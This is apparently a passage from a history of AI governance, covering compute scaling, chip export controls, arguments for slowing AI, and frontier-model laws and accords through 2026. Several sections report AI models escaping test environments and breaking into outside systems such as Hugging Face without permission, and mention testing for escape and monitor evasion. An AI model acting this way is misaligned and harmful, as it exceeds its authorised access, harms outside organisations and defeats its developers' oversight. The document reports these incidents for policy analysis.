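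Companies had a reason to keep spending. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan and colleagues found that when model size and the amount of text grow in the right proportion, loss falls with compute *C* roughly as

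loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by only about 11 percent, but the relationship held across many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate a larger run's loss before paying for it. The formula doesn't predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks.

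Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Training Google's PaLM, from April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24, on 6,144 chips. One Nvidia A100, a leading AI chip of the time, would have needed about 32 years at its theoretical top speed to train GPT-3 and about 250 years to train PaLM. McGinnis's objection that people can do AI research in a garage still held for many ideas, but nobody could have built these models there.

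The chips also came from very few companies. Nvidia designed most of the AI chips on the open market, TSMC manufactured Nvidia's most advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, made the machines that print the finest circuits. Branwen had argued years earlier that chip factories were few enough to control. Turchin and colleagues, writing in 2019, counted around 200 of these factories worldwide and considered them the scarcest input to AI, ahead of programmers, electricity and supercomputers. But they suspected the world might already have enough processors for AGI, especially graphics cards, just not in the right configuration.

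Chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly over very fast links, so a million gaming computers in separate homes are a poor substitute for one data center. A secret project on the scale of PaLM would have had to hide its purchases, its building and its electricity supply.

This made the largest projects easier to find, but an outsider who locates a data center still can't see what its chips are calculating. A finished model is also far easier to hide than the machines that trained it. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Controlling chips is therefore mainly a way to control training, and it has to work before somebody copies the trained model.

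### The export controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It also barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories without a license. The rules applied to many foreign-made chips too, because their makers relied on American technology. Japan and the Netherlands adopted related controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

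This was the first large test of whether a government could limit access to compute. The rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with a link of at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering China the A800, essentially an A100 with its link slowed to 400 so that the rule did not cover it. The Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of these slowed chips, and in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, a rival to leading American ones, on 2,048 similarly reduced chips.

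The US government also changed how strict its controls were. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for China. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in December announced it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200.

The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to get the best chips, which was possible only because there were so few suppliers. They are much weaker evidence that countries could agree on limits. The Commerce Department justified them by citing China's military modernization and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The United States adopted the controls to win the kind of race that, in the early catalogs, rules were meant to prevent.

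### Better algorithms and the limits of chip control

The main technical objection to relying on chips is that people learn to do more with fewer of them each year. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, with 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Language models had similar gains. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, a model four times its size, with about the same training compute. It did better mostly because DeepMind trained a smaller model on more text.

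Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that graphics processors are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. He predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back together, he wrote, they would only delay this unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

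If a dangerous model needed 10,000 chips today and the requirement halved every 16 months, it would need only about 156 after eight years. A fixed limit on chips would then be nearly useless against a determined group, so governments would have to keep tightening it. A cap on large training runs might even make the requirement fall faster by encouraging researchers to work on algorithms instead.

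But eight years is a long time in AI, and better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. As long as that holds, the most capable models should appear first in large data centers, where governments can find them. So the objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a halt of a few years.

### From one page of policy to a research field

Most people who worked on AGI safety in these years were still trying to design safe machines. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) updated Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. It gives public policy one of its seven sections, about a page of text, which is much less than it gives design problems such as reward functions and shutdown. It has no section on relinquishment or human enhancement. It also compares several organizations' research agendas for AGI safety, of which only the Future of Life Institute's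 covers legal, economic, political and military consequences.

Everitt and colleagues wrote that one could say public policy on AGI "does not exist", because governments rarely distinguished AGI from the rest of AI. Some authors they reviewed wanted a global regulator, while others feared losing the benefits of AI and preferred public funding for safety research. Seth Baum worried that researchers would look for ways around rules imposed on them, and recommended building social norms that would make developers want to be safe.

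Governments were already responding to AI progress by trying to catch up or get ahead, which was not what supporters of regulation had hoped for. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The match was a small version of the "AGI Sputnik" after which Goertzel and Pitt had expected governments to act. South Korea and Japan responded to it and to China's plans by investing heavily in AI. In 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world.

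In August 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which divided the subject into three areas. The first was the technical landscape, including how fast AI might advance and what inputs it needed. The second was politics, such as how companies and countries compete and whether they could verify an agreement. The third was what good governance of advanced AI would look like if people could cooperate to build it. The catalogs had graded each proposal in a few paragraphs, while Dafoe's agenda broke the proposals into questions that economists, lawyers and specialists in international relations could study for years.

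Institutions formed around this work. Dafoe led a center for AI governance at Oxford that became an independent organization in 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Four years earlier, GiveWell had estimated MIRI's whole annual budget at about $1 million. The Georgetown center published detailed studies of the chip supply chain. More research did not by itself make regulation more likely to work, but officials who wanted to act could now consult specialists.

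### Sorting by how many AIs a solution covers

Sotala and Yampolskiy had complained that people forget a solution must cover nearly every AGI. Turchin and colleagues based their 2019 classification on that requirement. A local solution makes one AI safe, for example by giving it the right goals or confining it. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They judged most proposals in the earlier survey to be local. A local solution can become global only if something spreads it, such as an international agreement or a first AI that becomes powerful enough to stop all others.

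They found four groups of global solutions:

- no AI, because of a ban or some other obstacle;
- one AI, which prevents anyone from building another;
- many AIs that police one another;
- humans as part of the AI, through uploading or brain implants.

Under this scheme, a design for safe AGI and a ban on AGI are no longer ranked against each other, because the design is a local solution and the ban is a global one.

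Turchin and colleagues nevertheless rejected bans about as firmly as the earlier authors had. They argued that a "no AI" solution would be unethical, because people would lose the benefits of AI, and that it would fail, because the pressure to build AI is strong. Enforcing it would take something close to a world government with the power to attack laboratories. They thought countries might accept that only after a spectacular accident, such as an AI-based computer virus that crashed hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants. They did suggest that a ban in the most developed countries might substitute for a worldwide one.

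They were no more hopeful about slowing AI, reasoning that one country can speed up by itself but slowing the whole field takes global cooperation. They found no measurable effect of the 2008 recession on AI progress, and concluded that only an economic collapse severe enough to disrupt world trade would slow it much. The recession is weak evidence about later years, because AI research was cheap in 2008, and a field that needs thousands of expensive chips is more vulnerable to a shortage of money.

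Among the proposals Turchin and colleagues favored were selling safety as a service, like antivirus software, and using many limited AI systems as the basis for worldwide surveillance and an "AI police". These would need at least as much monitoring as a ban, and would also need trustworthy AI. Turchin and colleagues estimated that most AI research came from about ten large companies. They took this as a sign that several AIs might take off at once, but it also meant that slowing AI down would require persuading or compelling only a few organizations.

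### Grace's case for slowing down

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published on December 22, 2022, challenged the habit of dismissing proposals to slow AI development. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, found it odd that people worried about extinction had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet considered it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of human beings.

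Grace collected the reasons people gave for avoiding the subject. Some expected a slowdown to hold back only the most careful developers and let China or a reckless company win. Others thought nobody could convince enough people of the danger. Calling for a slowdown could also look like a betrayal of friends. In August 2022 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". Alexander wrote that AI safety worked like that, and that two of the largest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

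Grace also suspected that some people had less respectable motives, such as hoping that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, disliking sounding like Luddites, or finding the work too interesting to oppose. Many also treated temporary delays as worthless. The catalogs of 2012–2016 had made the same mistake by dismissing temporary bans along with permanent ones. Grace used "slowing down" for anything from cutting general funding to halting one kind of work until it was safe. She thought even a couple of years might be valuable, because safety research would continue, politics might change, and public opinion might shift as quickly as it had about the coronavirus in February 2020.

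Grace listed valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, to show that restraint is ordinary. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning also advanced much more slowly than they could have. Even without a treaty, countries with very different cultures avoided editing babies' genes, and China imprisoned a scientist who did it. Grace also cited penicillin as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from the mold until 1939.

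These are better precedents than McKibben's, because many are recent and involve several countries. They still differ from AI in important ways. Most offered little military advantage, and the world slowed nuclear power while building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Governments could also restrict genetically modified crops before many businesses depended on them.

#### Is it an arms race?

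Grace's answer to the arms-race argument was a set of simple games with two players. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. In a "suicide race", everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, and builders also pay their 1. The third game mixes these two, with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. The payoffs to one player, "you", are:

| What happens | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of catastrophe |
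|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building is always the best choice in the arms race and never in the suicide race. In the mixed game, each player does best by doing what the other does, so neither has a reason to build if both are confident that the other will hold back.

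The result depends on the chance of catastrophe, *p*. A player who builds alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 45 percent. If the rival is building, building is still the better choice unless *p* is above 90 percent. Grace cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, and at that level the game is still an ordinary arms race.

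But Grace stressed that the numbers are invented, and they make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8 percent, which is within the researchers' range. The 90 percent figure doesn't change. So even a fairly small risk can make mutual restraint stable, but only a very high one would make a player stop once the rival has started. The practical difficulty is then convincing each side that the other has stopped, which is again the problem of verification.

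Grace also tried a more detailed model in which half of one side's safety work helps the other. In one example, the rival does no safety work, and unsafe AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The best strategy was still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because the rival's AI would then be halfway to full safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a careful team can't make its rival's AI any safer. Whether real competitors would use each other's safety research is uncertain.

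#### The replies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, gave two reasons for doubt. The first was the older worry that computing power would build up during a halt, and Shah added that algorithms would improve too. The second was that restrictions would tend to fall on companies that openly said they were building AGI and employed safety teams, and might miss those that claimed to make only powerful tools. A broad rule based on chips would partly meet the second objection, since it would apply whatever a company said it was building.

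Other critics wanted to save efforts to slow AI down for later. They thought an extra year with nearly dangerous systems might help safety research ten times as much as an extra year in 2022, because researchers could test their ideas on systems similar to the dangerous ones. They also thought politicians would probably be more willing to act by then. Their argument assumes that people will recognize the right time to slow down.

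A more serious reply concerned Grace's claim that avoiding dangerous AI could be as natural as not eating sand, since nobody wants to eat sand anyway. Developers repeatedly decide whether to build a model slightly better than the last one, which usually goes well and makes money, rather than deciding once whether to build a machine that might kill everyone. If nobody knows where the dangerous level is, each step can look reasonable, and the least worried laboratory can take the next one after everyone else has stopped. The simple games leave this out because they model a single choice whether to build.

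Some also doubted that governments would listen. Many governments still funded "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after a pandemic had killed millions. Defenders of Grace's view pointed to the chip controls as proof that Washington took AI more seriously than the risks of such research. But the same officials regarded staying ahead of China as plainly good and extinction by AI as speculation, so taking AI seriously could just as well lead them to speed up its development.

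### Why people changed their minds

Grace wrote that dismissing a slowdown had recently begun to seem a mistake to others too, and did not claim to have started the change. Some of the reasons people had at the time, according to the essay, were that years of technical work had not produced a safe design and that Yudkowsky had announced in April 2022 that MIRI did not expect to succeed. Grace also reported that friends who argued about the subject in person tended to move toward the essay's position.

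Later accounts of the essay's influence are less certain. About a year after publication, a reader who had been hesitant about an early draft judged it very influential, while admitting that this was hard to tell, and remembered a large shift toward slowing AI around the time it came out. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, three weeks before the essay appeared, and millions of people were trying it, so the timing alone can't show how much of the shift was due to the essay.

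Grace's essay gives little support to the idea that people reconsidered a slowdown because large training runs had made one enforceable. Most of its case rests on the history of other technologies and on the incentives of the people building AI. Reducing the supply of compute is one of eleven ways to slow AI that it lists, and a footnote quotes Yudkowsky's argument that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger.

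## 2023–2026: safety institutes and frontier-model laws

Goertzel and Pitt had expected governments to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", and ChatGPT was close to being one. By a widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million users within two months. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee to support an agency that would license the most capable models. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England on the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

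The first binding rules came in 2023. China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August, though they dealt mostly with what chatbots may say. In October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

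ChatGPT had convinced governments that AI was important, but not necessarily that it was dangerous, and a race followed, as it had after Sputnik. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the US government treated the release mainly as a reason to compete harder. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety.

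### Institutes that test but cannot forbid

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced one the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both test whether models can help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the British institute also studies whether models might escape human control. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

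These two institutes have much of the expertise but none of the authority that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted for their review boards. They cannot demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer, so a company can ignore results it dislikes. In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

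Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not bias or free speech. Its testing of frontier models continued much as before. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center still tests models for dangerous abilities by agreement with companies, but it also evaluates foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome.

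Wilson's treaty experts would have had no way to measure how dangerous an AI was. The institutes have partly solved that problem, but their measurements depend on how much compute they use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that AI agents solved harder problems when testers let them use more compute on each task, and that frontier capabilities appeared to advance at a different rate. A test that uses little compute can therefore make a model look safer than it will be when a customer uses more.

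### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that regulated AI systems according to their use. Programs that screened job applicants would face strict rules, but general-purpose models had no category of their own. Legislators added one after ChatGPT's release and agreed on the text in December 2023. The duties for these models took effect on August 2, 2025.

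Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union must document how it works, inform businesses that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-source models are exempt from some of this.) Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to:

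- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft.

The Commission can also place a smaller model in this class because of its abilities or number of users. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

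The EU's AI Act partly addresses the old worry that regulation only drives AI development elsewhere. It applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained, so a company that moved its laboratory would still have to comply unless it gave up the European market. But a government or company that kept its most powerful model for itself could avoid most of the Act's requirements.

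An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that it postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for other high-risk systems to August 2, 2028. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Sotala and Yampolskiy had instead expected rules for particular uses to arrive well before any that reached the research leading to AGI.

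### California, New York and the federal government

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, as well as versions modified with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations. When legislators passed it that August, Myrow (2024), in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, reported that companies would have to test large models for the ability to cause catastrophes. Companies would also have needed outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

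Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow it. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), the senator's office presented it as a disclosure law for the largest companies. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, with the same threshold of 10^26.

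SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its full duties apply to developers that have trained a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (DLA Piper, 2025). They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) also lists whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

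A company that publishes a poor plan and follows it may therefore comply. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to collect evidence. They argue that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but that the harm may come first if they wait. The approach instead lets companies design their own precautions and makes them show the results. Singer and colleagues also want California to expand its capacity for independent testing and ensure that it hears about serious incidents.

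New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The final version drops the prohibition and lowers the maximum fine to $3 million, but it creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this emphasis on disclosure, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed instructions.

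Republicans in Congress have tried to override such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration also asked Congress to act. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a plan that would override state laws and create no new regulator. The plan was still a proposal in July 2026, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November.

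The federal government meanwhile relied on companies' cooperation. According to the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), a June 2026 executive order offered companies a voluntary government review up to 30 days before they released a model. It also instructed the National Security Agency to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The White House had canceled a signing ceremony in May after David Sacks, a presidential adviser, objected to the voluntary review.

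### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

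The federal response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

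1. Staff monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical harm, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

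The arrangement resembles the way banks divide responsibility for financial risk, but banks also have regulators who can punish them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that it mentions no penalties. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

The text leaves open whether the measures could later become law. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the text "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance preferred working with the companies to regulating them. The administration could have asked Congress that same week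 to make the four layers compulsory, but it chose not to.

### Defining the dangerous models by counting operations

Goertzel and Pitt had argued that nobody could draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI. Legislators avoided the problem by counting the operations used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether a machine is intelligent. For comparison, 10^25 operations is about four times what Google used to train PaLM in 2022, and 10^26 is about forty times.

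The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges that some models above a threshold may be harmless, that some below it may not be, and that better algorithms gradually weaken the link between compute and danger. Growing budgets also mean that an increasing number of ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that the number of new models covered each year would be steadier, at 14 to 16, if the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest training run so far.

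Better algorithms have turned out to be the more urgent problem. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 work on scaling laws, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the forum user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more.

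The laws treat a model below 10^26 differently. Suppose a company trains one with 5 × 10^25 operations:

| Rule | Threshold | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, or lower if the Commission decides | Yes, with all the duties for systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The model is not a "frontier model", though the company stays covered if it has trained another one above the line |
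| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 | Much as in California |
| White House Accord | None | Yes, if the company considers it a frontier model, but nothing is binding |

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report and disclose incidents only for frontier models, so very capable models below its training-compute threshold are exempt from both duties. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay under it by moving work to a later stage. Anthropic publishes safety reports on very capable models below the threshold anyway, but if a competitor stopped doing so, California would have little to enforce under SB 53.

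The European threshold will take longer to become outdated. OpenAI found that the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance halved every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden's order set the American threshold, would take only about 2 × 10^25 in December 2026. That is far below the American threshold but still twice the European one. It would fall below the European threshold after about another 16 months, though the computation needed for language models may be falling faster. The Commission can lower its threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new threshold from 2027.

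In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's loss before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A limit on loss alone could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. Kaplan would combine tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new AI it does by itself.

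Legislators also had to define a reportable accident, and the difficulty of doing so became clear within months. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, state officials decided the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original bill. California's threshold was too high by the standard of aviation, where a regulator would want to hear about a near miss because it is a chance to learn before anyone dies.

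### How far the rules lagged

Sotala and Yampolskiy also expected law to arrive after the technology, and it did. The delays since ChatGPT's release vary a great deal:

| Rule | Date it applied | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules for public chatbots | August 2023 | 8 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 11 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 |
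| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 37 |
| The Commission's power to enforce the EU duties | August 2026 | 44 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 49 |

Executive orders came quickest, and one was revoked just as quickly. Laws passed by democratic parliaments took about three years, which is fast for legislation, but AI kept advancing in the meantime. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025) reports that the best score on its index of abilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When European legislators agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023, no company had released a reasoning model. By the time the Commission could enforce the Act's duties, AI models were finding unknown flaws in software and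 breaking into real companies.

The delay has done less harm where legislators set a goal and left the method open. A duty to assess serious risks covers reasoning models as well as older chatbots, but a training-compute threshold such as 10^26 operations can become outdated before the law takes effect. Wilson had wanted the same flexibility in the AGI treaty.

### Lobbying

Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that interest groups would influence any law on AGI. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047. Unusually for a state bill, eight members of Congress from California also intervened against it. Its supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, an actors' union, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Before the final votes, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models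 and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

Companies also shaped SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes how legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The July 2025 version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 to binding rules for general-purpose models and preferred codes of conduct. France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 more than forty European companies asked the European Commission to postpone much of the AI Act for two years.

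Lobbying has since extended to elections. In August 2025 investors and executives, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. One of its earliest targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

This record supports the old prediction that a law might pass in a weak form. So far there is less evidence for the related worry that regulation would protect established companies from new ones. SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, and the EU Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to models that are expensive to train. Companies can also influence regulation more subtly, through expertise. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one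 has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, and companies and governments recruit from the same small group.

### What the developers supported

In 2012 supporters of regulation needed to persuade AI developers that AGI was dangerous. By 2023 the heads of the leading companies were warning of extinction themselves, which Sotala and Yampolskiy had not foreseen. Agreement about the danger did not produce agreement about the rules:

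| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs, after amendments | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | Signed |

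The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU Act. All five signed the accord, which is the only one of the three not backed by a law.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI opposed it, then changed its position after its models hacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) by amending it to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). An accident had won support for regulation, which was expected in the catalogs to require arguments, though a company facing questions from regulators also has ordinary reasons to sound cooperative. California's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas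 OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

A company's public support for rules also doesn't guarantee that it behaves well internally. On the day of the White House signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. This is close to Sotala and Yampolskiy's fear that developers might follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose.

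Outside evaluators could help, and Anthropic has given some of them unusual access, including METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, mainly to keep it from competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where they can't check its reasons. An inspector with legal powers could at least show the evidence to a government in confidence.

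### Who could stop a training run

None of the measures adopted in the United States gives officials a general power to halt the training of a dangerous model. Biden's order required companies to report large training runs but did not let the government block them. Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek fines, but a $1 million fine is small for a company that spends far more than that on a single model. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to stop training and shut down finished models, and by allowing a court to order a company to act if there was an imminent threat to public safety. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) was still asking Congress, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for legislation with speed limits on AI development.

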